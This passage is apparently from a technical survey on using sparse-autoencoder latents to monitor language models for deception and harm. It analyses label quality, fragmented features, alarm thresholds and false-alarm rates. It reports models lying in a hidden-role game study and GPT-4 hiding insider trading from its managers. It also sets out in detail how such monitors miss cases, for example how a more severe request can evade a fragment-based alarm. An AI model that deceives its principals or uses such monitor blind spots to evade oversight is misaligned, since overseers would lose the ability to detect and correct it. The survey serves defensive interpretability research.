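### Features without a latent

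Researchers can't list all the features in a language model, so they need artificial data to measure how many a dictionary misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, each with its own direction. Each activation contained 20 features on average. The most common feature appeared in about 6 percent of activations and the rarest in 3 in a million. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, so each feature could have had its own latent.

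All four SAE types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 percent. An inventory based on any of these three would list 3,200 latents but contain fewer than 300 of the true features. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. So rarity is not the only cause of failure, and the SAE's design matters a lot. The test is also more crowded than a language model. Twenty features at a time share 100 dimensions, while the SAEs the same researchers trained on Gemma-2-2B used 80 to 320 latents in 2,304 dimensions. The 9 percent figure shouldn't be applied to real models, but it shows that a dictionary can explain most of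 the variance and still miss most of the features.

This test has no manifolds, so tiling can't explain the missing features. A model with tiled manifolds would have both tiling and missing features. An overseer who finds no latent for a rare kind of deception can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

### What could "100 deception features" mean?

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, report 112 deception features in Qwen3-4B. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but use their latents to reconstruct the output of part of a layer from its input. Their prompts had a system message containing a secret word and an instruction to keep it hidden, followed by a user message asking for the word. They looked for latents connected with words such as "private" and "hidden", and kept those that could change whether the model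 revealed the secret.

Lim and colleagues' list has 112 rows but only 108 different latents, because one latent appears three times and two others appear twice. Twenty-nine rows are labelled only "secret". Some of these could be one feature appearing at successive layers, but six come from layer 4. Only two labels contain the word "deception". Most concern secrecy, hiding, privacy, negation or disclosure, and keeping a secret on instruction isn't deception in the usual sense. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard definition of a deception feature and that their manual selection may be biased.

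A count based on effects would be much smaller. Turning down two latents, labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", made the model reveal the secret in every case where it had withheld it. Turning down pairs drawn from the other eight most frequent latents did so 46 percent of the time on average. This result covers only one task and one strength of intervention, so it doesn't prove that the model has two deception features either.

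Other counts mainly reflect how many latents researchers chose to examine. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes experiments with over 100 hand-selected latents from an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, on topics including deception, scheming, identity and reporting.

The claim that a model has 100 deception features can mean only that one search of one dictionary returned 100 latents. The model itself could have more or fewer. If the count rose to 200 for a later version of the model, the cause could be a larger dictionary, a different seed or a broader search, with no change in how the model represents deception.

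A count of only the latents that survive retraining still depends on how those latents are selected, though it seems a clear improvement on counting them all. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents seven times and arrived at a stable core of 197. They copied the core's encoder directions from each round to the next, so the rounds were not independent tests. They also selected latents for their influence on next-word prediction, which would tend to exclude features that rarely affect it.

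Groups of related latents would be a better unit to count than single latents. The 77 month-name latents might form one group, and the six "secret" latents at layer 4 might form another. The number of groups still depends on how similar two latents must be to belong to the same group, and a simple similarity rule could split one ring into several groups.

An overseer can also report how many dimensions each group's activity spans. A ring spans two dimensions whether a dictionary covers it with 12 latents or 77, so the count doesn't grow when the dictionary divides the ring more finely. The overseer must choose a cutoff for how much variance the dimensions should capture. For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cutoff of 95 percent gave six dimensions.

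The most useful number for monitoring is the share of known cases that the latents cover. Suppose an overseer has 100 confirmed examples of deception, and 60 of them activate at least one of 100 "deception" latents. The latents miss the other 40 examples. If the ten best latents cover 58 examples, the other 90 latents add only two. Unlike counts of latents, groups or dimensions, coverage can reveal a missing feature, provided the examples include it. The overseer must also report the false-alarm rate, since a latent that fires on every input would cover all 100 examples.

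## What do the labels on fragments leave out?

When overseers search a dictionary for latents about deception, they search the latents' labels. The usual tests check each label against one latent at a time, so a label can pass even if its latent covers only a small part of a variable.

### How a latent gets its label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each latent was active. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B, the explainer, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent, with the activating words marked and their activation strengths listed, and it wrote the label. They put the cost at $200 per million latents.

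A second model, the scorer, then tests the label on other passages. In detection scoring, it predicts from the label which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and judges whether those are the words that activate the latent. A label that names the right words but omits their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for detection scores.

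The label depends on which passages the explainer receives. When Paulo and colleagues gave it only the passages with the strongest activations, it wrote concise, specific labels that fitted the weaker activations poorly. When they sampled passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the labels covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

### Accurate labels for two ends of a range

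Goodfire reports that two latents sit at opposite ends of the temperature manifold in Llama-3.1-8B. One is labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Each label is accurate where its latent fires, but neither indicates that the two latents belong to the same variable.

The labelling procedure makes this likely. Suppose a latent's activation is strongest at 10 degrees Fahrenheit and falls to zero by 45. The explainer is given passages about blizzards and frostbite, and correctly labels the latent "cold weather". It gets no passages about 60-degree days, because the latent doesn't fire on them. Sampling weaker activations would add some passages about chilly days, but none about warm ones.

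The label also omits how the latent's value relates to the temperature. For a latent at the cold end of the range, a higher value may mean colder weather. For one in the middle, the value rises and then falls as the temperature increases, so one value can correspond to two temperatures. The same problem affects the character-count latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fires between about 35 and 55 characters, where a middling value could mean about 40 characters or about 50.

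Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects a fragment alone may even see a meaning that isn't there. Suppose a latent responds to years ending in 7. If the passages that activate it most strongly all happened to be about the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the explainer might label it "Asian economies".

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding a related problem, "incoherent splitting", in which two latents divide a concept along an arbitrary boundary. For example, one pair from a Gemma-2-9B dictionary of 16,384 latents responds to tokens that start with "sta". Each latent in such a pair can look sensible alone, so testing latents one at a time won't catch the problem. With the tool, a person compares latents in pairs, by default only those whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.4.

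The cold and heat latents would probably pass this check. Their directions may differ too much for the tool to pair them, and even if it paired them, a reviewer would see two distinct and meaningful topics. The comparison wouldn't show whether any latent responds to the temperatures in between.

### Does the latent fire only on its label, and on all of it?

A label score can hide two separate failures. The latent may fire on texts that the label doesn't describe, or stay silent on texts that it does. If $A$ means that the latent is active and $C$ that the text matches its label, the two quantities to measure are

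$$P(C \mid A) \quad \text{and} \quad P(A \mid C)$$

The first is the label's precision, and the second is the latent's recall for that label. One can be high while the other is low.

Standard tests measure precision much better than recall. Karvonen and colleagues score each label on 14 passages: two with the highest activations, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten random ones. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is about cold weather and the "cold weather" latent fires on only half of these. The chance that the ten random passages include one that the latent misses is about 0.5 percent. The label will therefore almost always get full marks, although the latent misses half of the passages about cold weather.

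Random passages also do little to show that a label is too broad. Few of them mention the weather, so the label "weather" would score about as well as "cold weather".

One way to test a label is to write new texts from it and see whether the latent activates. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure clarity and reports it separately from three others. Responsiveness measures how well a latent's activations separate natural texts that match the label from those that don't. Purity measures whether strong activations occur only on matching texts, and faithfulness measures whether changing the latent makes the model write about the labelled concept. One latent responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labelled "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high. Only clarity revealed that the label was too broad, because texts written from the label did not reliably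 activate the latent.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a more extreme case from Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their labels. The site described one latent as web development instructions, but texts generated from that description did not activate it at all. The latent responded to material about the programming language Dart, a much narrower subject than the label suggested.

Another remedy is to choose harder negatives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds as many as 50 passages on which the latent does not activate but another latent with a similar decoder direction does. For the cold-weather latent, these might include passages about cool days, which would count against the label "weather" because it wrongly predicts that the latent will activate on them.

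Responsiveness and purity also ignore borderline texts, which is a problem for continuous variables. To calculate these scores, Puri and colleagues have a language model rate each text as a clear match, a partial match or no match for the label, and they discard the partial matches. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes writing labels in a structured language instead of free text, scores labels the same way. A 45-degree day is arguably a partial match for "cold weather", so discarding partial matches removes the edge of the latent's range, where an overseer most needs to know whether the latent fires.

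### Measuring sensitivity without a label

When a latent does not fire on a text written from its label, the problem could be with either the label or the latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by not using the label. It defines sensitivity as the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to those that already activate it.

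They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. They then run the new texts through the model and SAE and calculate the share that activates the latent. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. After inspecting samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

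Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired on shortened passages. Most of these were sensitive, but of the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. A latent with a good label score can therefore still miss often, though severe cases were uncommon in this sample.

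To check that the new texts were similar to the original passages, people compared the two without knowing which were which. They rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its activating passages, and gave 83 percent of genuine activating passages the same rating. Only one of the 62 failed texts looked unrelated, so poor imitation doesn't explain most of the misses.

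Individual scores are less certain, because each rests on ten texts. A latent that fires on 70 percent of similar texts has about a 15 percent chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. Some of the 82 latents may therefore have scored lower than they would on a larger sample. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 23 lowest scores.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka. The filters removed 51 percent of latents at the smaller size and 79 percent at the larger one, which makes the two sizes harder to compare. The filters also removed rare latents, and many safety-relevant behaviours are rare.

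A fragment can have perfect sensitivity. If the cold-weather latent fires on every new text about cold weather, it scores 1.0, even if it never fires at other temperatures. Sensitivity measures gaps within a latent's own range, such as those left by absorption, but not how much of the variable lies outside that range. Very fine tiling might still lower sensitivity. If a latent covers only 30 to 35 degrees, a human judge may see no difference between the texts it fires on and a new one that mentions 38, but the latent won't fire on the new text.

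### Deception labels in a game of lying

These tests measure how well labels describe ordinary text, but an overseer needs to know whether a latent labelled "deception" fires when a model deceives. *The Secret Agenda*, by Caleb DeLeeuw and colleagues, tested this with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden loyalties.

The prompt includes an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win" and a scripted history of five rounds. The model is secretly the Fascist Leader, and its side wins immediately if the other players elect the model president. In round six, two players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The model would probably lose the game if it told the truth, but could win by lying. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but no one enforces them and a new president can pardon the offence.

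All 38 models lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so this result is weak evidence of how often each one lies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied in every trial, while Grok 3 lied in two of ten. All six models that played a version with snails and slugs instead of political parties also lied at least once.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then searched a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for labels related to deception. They checked the matching latents on lies from the game and on a few transcripts from an earlier study in which GPT-4 hid insider trading from its managers.

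| Latent | Label | Response to the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Silent in most examples |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Silent in most examples |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Silent in most examples |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Silent in most examples |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

The paper reports no firing rates and no comparison with honest answers in the same game. The prompt repeatedly mentions secret roles, so latent 5665 may have responded to those and not to the lie. In the insider-trading transcripts, Gemma was reading another model's deception, and its internal activity may be different when it deceives someone itself.

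Given their labels, we would expect some of these latents not to fire. "Misinformation in news contexts", for example, doesn't describe a speech in a party game. An explainer that reads web text will also tend to label a latent "deception" if it fires on passages about deception. But "I am a Liberal" isn't about deception, and it is a lie only because of the role the model has been given.

### Changing the latents

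DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering, which means raising or lowering a latent while the model runs. They used Goodfire's tool for Llama 3.3 70B, where a setting of −1 fully suppresses a latent and +1 maximises it. They tested over 100 latents in the snails and slugs version. Turning down any single latent with a deception-related label did not stop the lie. The model lied when the latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either extreme. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it could suppress at least some topics.

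They describe three exceptions. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Maximising a latent labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. The last two results show that a latent's label can be a poor guide to its effect, since one label concerned grammar and the other described the victims of deception.

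A label based on when a latent fires may not predict the effect of steering that latent. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that, in general, activation data alone can't determine the effect of an intervention. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent ranked highest on activation evidence barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

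Conversely, a latent can have a clear effect on what the model writes even when the texts that activate it have no simple description. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words related to reputation. A latent that helps to produce lies could likewise have a label that is vague or doesn't mention lying, and a search for "deception" would then miss it.

### Insider trading without labels

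In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues chose latents without using their labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a Llama 70B model to trade on inside information, and sorted its responses by whether it executed a trade, found one without executing it, or did neither, which they called a refusal. They then compared average latent activations between executed trades and refusals, using one SAE for an 8B Llama model and another for a 70B model. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, the two groups formed visibly separate clusters with both SAEs.

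This suggests that many latents together carry information that a search for "deception" misses. But the experiment compares trading with refusing, and neither requires a lie. The most distinctive latents in the 8B dictionary had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These latents may reflect the wording of the prompts or the format of a trade order. DeLeeuw and colleagues chose them because they differed between the groups and don't report testing them on new prompts, so the result doesn't show how well they would work as a detector.

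### Three explanations for the silence

DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had no computing budget, ran too few trials on most models to draw statistical conclusions, and lost some records when a hosting service closed. They also acknowledge that how models behave when told to win ruthlessly is little evidence of whether they would deceive unprompted.

Their results fit at least three explanations. Deception could be fragmented, with other latents covering this kind of lie. The labels could be wrong, and the inactive latents could represent something else. Or the dictionary could have no latent for the relevant feature. The study doesn't test which is correct. Steering one latent at a time can't tell them apart, because if deception is fragmented, suppressing one fragment would leave the others active.

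A better experiment would make the same sentence true in some games and false in others. For example, "I am a Liberal" is true when the model plays a Liberal and false when it plays the Fascist Leader. Researchers could train a linear probe on the original activations to distinguish the true statements from the lies, check that it wasn't just reading the assigned role, and then apply it to the SAE's reconstruction. If the probe worked on the original activations but failed on the reconstruction, the SAE would be losing the information. If it worked on both, researchers could see which latents carry the difference. Many latents, each active on some of the lies, would suggest fragmentation, while one reliable latent with an unrelated label would suggest a labelling error.

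### What a label for a group would have to state

A label for a group of latents should name the variable they share, such as air temperature, and list where each latent starts to fire, peaks and stops. For example, it might list one latent that fires below 45 degrees and peaks at 10, and another that fires above 85. These ranges should be measured on texts that cover all the variable's values, because the passages where a latent fires most strongly don't show the values at which it doesn't fire.

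Some automatic labelling systems already write such texts. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe an agent that proposes competing explanations of a latent and tests them with targeted prompts. They report that this produces sharper labels than a single pass. To label a group of latents, the agent would need to vary the topic and wording as well as the temperature, because a range measured only on weather reports might not hold for other texts.

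The label also needs an error rate for the group as a whole. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a game-playing network, notes that a group can be less precise than any of its members if they fire correctly on the same cases but make different mistakes. Suppose five latents all fire on the same 90 true cases, and each also fires on 10 false cases that none of the others fire on. Each latent is 90 percent precise, but the group fires on 90 true cases and 50 false ones, so its precision is 64 percent.

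Finally, the label should list the cases that no latent covers. If the two temperature latents were the only members of their group, the label would list temperatures from 45 to 85 degrees. For a group of the four mostly inactive deception latents, the list would include most of the lies told in the Secret Agenda game.

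## What does fragmentation do to an alarm's misses and false alarms?

To turn a group of latents into an alarm, an overseer has to choose thresholds and a rule for combining the latents. No study has measured how a dictionary divides a danger that varies by degree, so the examples of severity, dilution and false alarms here are calculations from the definitions.

### An alarm on one part of a scale

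Suppose a model represents the severity of requests on a scale from 0 to 10, and requests are spread evenly along it. A dictionary splits the scale into ten latents, each active over one unit. The overseer wants an alarm for requests at 6 or above, but finds only the latent for 6 to 7 and sets a threshold on its activation.

This alarm catches one of the four dangerous units, so its recall is 25 percent. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because at a severity of 9 the latent's value is zero. A request at 9 gets the same score as a harmless one at 2 and a lower score than one at 6.5, so someone could avoid setting off the alarm by making a request more dangerous.

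The recall of 25 percent assumes that requests are spread evenly across severities. If each one-point range of severity instead has half as many requests as the range below it, 8 in 15 dangerous requests fall between 6 and 7, and recall rises to 53 percent. The missed requests are still the most severe ones. A test set with examples only between 6 and 7 would hide the problem, because recall on it would be 100 percent.

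Latents often overlap, as Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose the latent's value peaks at severity 6.5 and falls in a straight line to zero at 5.5 and 7.5. With a threshold just above zero, the alarm fires on everything from 6 to 7.5, which is 37.5 percent of the dangerous requests, but also on everything between 5.5 and 6, which is 8.3 percent of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold to half the peak removes these false alarms but brings recall back down to 25 percent. A linear probe whose score rises steadily with severity would catch every dangerous request with a single threshold at 6.

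Absorption also leaves gaps, but they needn't be at one end of a scale. For example, the "starts with S" latent didn't fire on "short".

Researchers who search for latents by how often they fire also have to allow for splitting. *Many Are My Names* (2026) looks for latents that characterise a chat model's assistant persona. If such a feature had a single latent, that latent might fire on almost every sample, but if the feature is split evenly among $C$ latents, each fires on only about $1/C$ of them. The study assumes 2.5 latents per feature, so it requires a latent to fire on 40 percent of samples. It raises this to 60 percent for words such as "you", which can occur several times in a sample. A lower requirement helps researchers find the fragments, but an alarm on only one fragment still misses the cases where only the others fire.

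### Dilution and rules for combining latents

In dilution, several latents fire on every case, but each may be too weak to reach its threshold. For example, a dangerous request might add a vector of length 1 to the activation, which the dictionary splits equally over nine latents with perpendicular directions. Each latent then has a value of 1/3, because the squares of the nine values must add up to 1. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 on each latent would miss every case, even though the SAE reconstructs the signal exactly. With $m$ latents, each would have a value of $1/\sqrt{m}$.

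The overseer can combine the latents' values into one score in several ways:

$$\text{maximum} = \max_i z_i, \qquad \text{sum} = \sum_i z_i, \qquad \text{norm} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2}$$

For the diluted signal, the maximum is 0.33, the sum is 3 and the norm is 1. If a single latent carried the whole signal, all three would be 1. So only the norm doesn't depend on how the dictionary divides the signal among perpendicular latents.

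Harmless text also contributes to these scores, so we compare the rules at the same false-alarm rate, with each rule firing on 1 percent of harmless inputs. We assume that harmless text gives each of nine latents independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how long the signal must be for each rule to catch half of the true cases.

| Rule | Signal in one latent | Signal spread evenly over nine |
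|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Sum | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Norm | 3.7 | 3.7 |

With 100 latents the differences are larger. The maximum needs a signal of length 3.7 if the signal is in one latent and about 13 if it is spread evenly. The sum needs 23 for one latent and 2.3 for an even spread, and the norm needs about 6 in both cases.

The statistics paper *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) proves related results. If only the signal's total size is known, a test based on the sum of squares (the norm squared) has the best worst-case chance of detecting it, but a test based on the maximum can do much better if a few coordinates carry the signal. The maximum therefore suits a shattered variable, and the norm is safer when the overseer doesn't know how the dictionary has divided the variable. The exact lengths would differ for a real SAE, whose latents are zero on most inputs and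 never negative.

When decoder directions overlap, the norm of the latents' values differs from the length of the vector they add. For example, if two latents each have a value of 0.5 and the cosine between their directions is 0.8, the norm of their values is 0.71, but the vector they add together has length 0.95. Dalili and Mahdavi avoid this problem by using the length of the total vector that a group of directions adds to the reconstruction as the group's score.

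Taking the maximum, sum or norm doesn't work if the overseer includes all ten latents on the severity scale. If each latent is 1 within its own range and 0 elsewhere, all three scores are 1 at every severity, so the alarm can detect that the variable is present but can't distinguish a severity of 2 from a severity of 9.

The overseer could include only the four latents whose ranges lie above 6, or multiply each latent by the midpoint of its range and add the results. The second method recovers the severity to within half a unit. Either way, the overseer first needs labelled examples from across the scale to learn which latent covers which part. Chanin and colleagues' sparse probes, which fit weights to a few latents, also need labelled examples.

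### False alarms from a group of latents

The simplest group alarm fires whenever any of its latents passes its own threshold. Each latent then adds its own false alarms. If each misfires on one harmless token in 100,000, and all misfires are independent, the chance that $m$ latents produce at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{mn}$$

In a harmless conversation of 1,000 tokens, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 percent with one latent, 4 percent with four and 18 percent with twenty. Over a million such conversations, moving from one latent to twenty would raise the number sent for review from about 10,000 to 181,000. In a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens, even one latent would misfire nine times on average, so the alarm would flag nearly every such prompt.

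Developers of linear probes face a similar problem when they combine scores over many tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that looked for requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of these requests. A probe that added up the highest scores from 20 detectors missed none, but it fired on 82 percent of harmless long prompts. A third probe, which used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3 percent of the requests and fired on 1.2 percent of the harmless prompts. The probes also differed in other ways, so the combining rule may not explain the whole difference.

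False alarms from different latents needn't be independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the limits on their combined rate. If each of $m$ opportunities for an alarm has a false-alarm rate of $p$, the combined rate is between $p$ and $mp$, or 100 percent if $mp$ is higher. Twenty latents that each flag 1 percent of harmless conversations have a combined rate of 1 percent if they all flag the same conversations, and 20 percent if no two flag the same one. If the latents are independent, the rate is 18 percent, which is close to the upper limit.

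Near-duplicate latents would probably misfire together, so they would add few false alarms but also catch few new cases. Shattered latents rarely fire on the same token, but a long conversation can activate several of them at different points. We therefore can't infer how often they flag the same conversation from how they divide the variable.

A single latent's misfires can also cluster within conversations. If they always come ten to a conversation, the latent flags about 0.1 percent of conversations instead of 1 percent, even though its rate per token is the same. An overseer should therefore measure false alarms per conversation as well as per token.

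Requiring two latents to fire on the same token would greatly reduce false alarms. For twenty independent latents, the share of harmless conversations flagged would fall from 18 percent to about 0.002 percent. Related latents often respond to similar text, so the real reduction would probably be smaller. The rule could work well for a diluted variable, because several latents fire on every true case, but it would miss nearly every case of a shattered variable, because two latents rarely fire on the same token.

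### The cost of higher thresholds

The overseer can instead raise the thresholds until the whole group flags only 1 percent of harmless conversations. If the group has twenty independent latents, each one can then misfire only once in two million tokens.

The loss in recall depends on how far apart a latent's values are on true cases and harmless tokens. In this example, a latent's values on harmless tokens are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each true case has one relevant token, on which the correct latent's values are normally distributed with mean 5 and the same standard deviation. Limiting misfires to one in 100,000 tokens requires a threshold of 4.26, which catches 77 percent of the true cases in the latent's range. Limiting them to one in two million requires a threshold of 4.89, which lowers recall to 54 percent.

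The table applies these assumptions to the shattered severity scale. The last row adds sixteen latents that have nothing to do with severity.

| Latents in the alarm | Thresholds | Harmless conversations flagged | Dangerous requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent for 6 to 7 | 4.26 | 1% | 19% |
| The four latents from 6 to 10 | 4.26 | 4% | 77% |
| The four latents from 6 to 10 | 4.56 | 1% | 67% |
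| The same four and sixteen irrelevant ones | 4.89 | 1% | 54% |

The group of four latents, even with its thresholds raised, catches more than three times as many dangerous requests as the single latent at the same false-alarm rate. Adding the sixteen irrelevant latents then lowers recall by 13 percentage points. An overseer should therefore add latents that catch dangerous requests the others miss, and leave out those that only have a promising label.

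If large values on harmless text are more common than a normal distribution predicts, which is possible, the thresholds have to rise further. If the chance of a misfire falls exponentially with the threshold, cutting misfires from one in 100,000 tokens to one in two million requires raising the threshold by 26 percent, compared with 15 percent under the normal distribution.

### How many examples does calibration take?

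Calibration means using examples to choose the thresholds. To check that a latent fires when it should, the overseer needs true cases from its part of the variable. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed to activate every fragment at least once. For $N$ fragments and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, the number of examples must satisfy

$$n \ge (N-1)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}\right)$$

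A 95 percent chance of seeing all 50 fragments requires at least 336 examples. This bound assumes a fixed dictionary, independently drawn examples and exactly one active latent per example. The exact number is 341 if all 50 fragments are equally common, and larger if they are not. If a fragment covers one case in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 examples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. On a severity scale, the rarest fragments may be the most dangerous.

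Activating every fragment takes fewer examples when the fragments overlap. If each example activates five of the 50 latents and all the latents are equally common, 66 examples are enough. An overseer who knows what the variable is can also write examples for each part of the scale, and 50 well-chosen ones might activate every fragment. But one example per fragment gives almost no information about recall, and twenty per fragment would take 1,000 examples even if the overseer could choose them perfectly.

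Keeping the false-alarm rate within a target also requires harmless examples. Suppose the overseer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless conversations. The threshold is too low if all $m$ scores happen to fall below the level needed to meet the target. For a target of 5 percent, the probability of this is $0.95^m$. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 conversations to bring this probability down to 5 percent. By the same formula, a target of 1 percent takes 299 conversations to reach the same probability.

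Setting a separate threshold for each of many latents takes far more data than setting one threshold on their combined score. To keep the combined false alarm rate of twenty latents to 1 percent without assuming independence, the overseer can allow each latent a rate of 0.05 percent. Each threshold then needs about 6,000 harmless conversations, and more for 95 percent confidence in all twenty thresholds at once. A single threshold on the combined score needs only 299. It also accounts for any dependence between the latents, because the overseer measures the group's false alarms directly. The overseer must first choose the rule for combining the latents, using other data, and may need to rescale latents whose typical values are very different.

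These guarantees hold only if the alarm is used on the same kind of text it was calibrated on. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to hijack an AI agent. A threshold meant to flag at most 10 percent of cases during safe attempts flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7 percent. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result this high would have had a 0.17 percent chance of occurring. On a second benchmark, Gao set no threshold because there were only 23 independent harmless examples for calibration, and a 10 percent target requires 29.

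The best threshold also depends on how the overseer weighs misses against false alarms. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, partly because attacks are rare. An overseer who minimises a weighted average like this could still miss every case in a rare fragment, because those cases would hardly affect the average. The overseer should therefore check recall separately for each part of the scale.

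In a BatchTopK dictionary, the latents that fire on a token depend on the other text in the batch, so the same conversation could set off an alarm in one batch and not in another. *MetaSAEs* (2026) solves this by giving each latent a fixed threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as it did under batch selection. The overseer may still need a different threshold to reach a particular false-alarm rate.

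### When the dictionary or the model changes

An overseer can't simply copy thresholds to a retrained dictionary, because many of the old latents may have no match in it. Paulo and Belrose found many such unmatched latents when they changed only the random seed. Even a close match may cover a slightly different range of the variable.

For example, a retrained dictionary might divide the severity scale at 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and so on. If the overseer replaces the old latent for 6 to 7 with the new one for 5.5 to 6.5, recall falls from 25 to 12.5 percent, and the alarm now fires on 8.3 percent of harmless requests. Replacing all four old latents with the new ones from 5.5 to 9.5 gives the same false alarm rate and 87.5 percent recall, because the alarm misses requests above 9.5. Retraining can also change the size of a latent's values, so the old threshold may be wrong even if the latent still covers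 the same range.

Latents that recur across training runs may be easier to match. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several runs and started a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief training, its reconstructions were nearly as good as an ordinary dictionary's. They didn't test alarm thresholds, so an overseer would still have to check these on the new dictionary.

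Updating the language model can cause similar problems even if the monitor stays the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, updated the models and ran the unchanged probes again. Duan measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random true case above a random harmless one. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of tests after fine-tuning with small added weight matrices (LoRA), but in only 1.9 percent after quantization, which stores or processes a model's numbers at lower precision. Across all updates, the harmfulness probes' recall at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

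Retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present but its direction had shifted. In a smaller set of tests, realigning the activations without any labelled examples repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan tested only probes, but SAE latents probably have the same weakness because they are also computed along fixed encoder directions. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after every fine-tuning, which would also be wise for monitors that use SAE latents.

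## How well do sparse features detect safety-relevant behaviour?

The alarm calculations used an invented severity scale. If a real model represents harm or deception along a single line from the decoder's bias, one latent may be enough to detect it. Researchers have mapped the geometry of refusal in some detail, but they know much less about harmfulness and even less about deception.

### Do safety concepts have a shape?

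*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises early evidence suggesting that refusal has only one dimension. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from the activations of chat models stopped the models refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "cones" of up to five dimensions in every model tested. A cone is a set of perpendicular directions whose non-negative mixtures all control refusal. If activations fill five dimensions, exact reconstruction needs at least five active latents, so a dictionary that allows only a few could fragment them. But the researchers looked for directions that control refusal when added or removed. Ordinary prompts may use only a small part of the cone, and a dictionary only has to reconstruct the activations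 in its training data.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of prompt that models refuse, including hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions with missing information. It computed a direction for each kind by subtracting the average activation on 32 benign prompts from the average on 32 prompts that called for refusal. In Gemma-2-9B-it, these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

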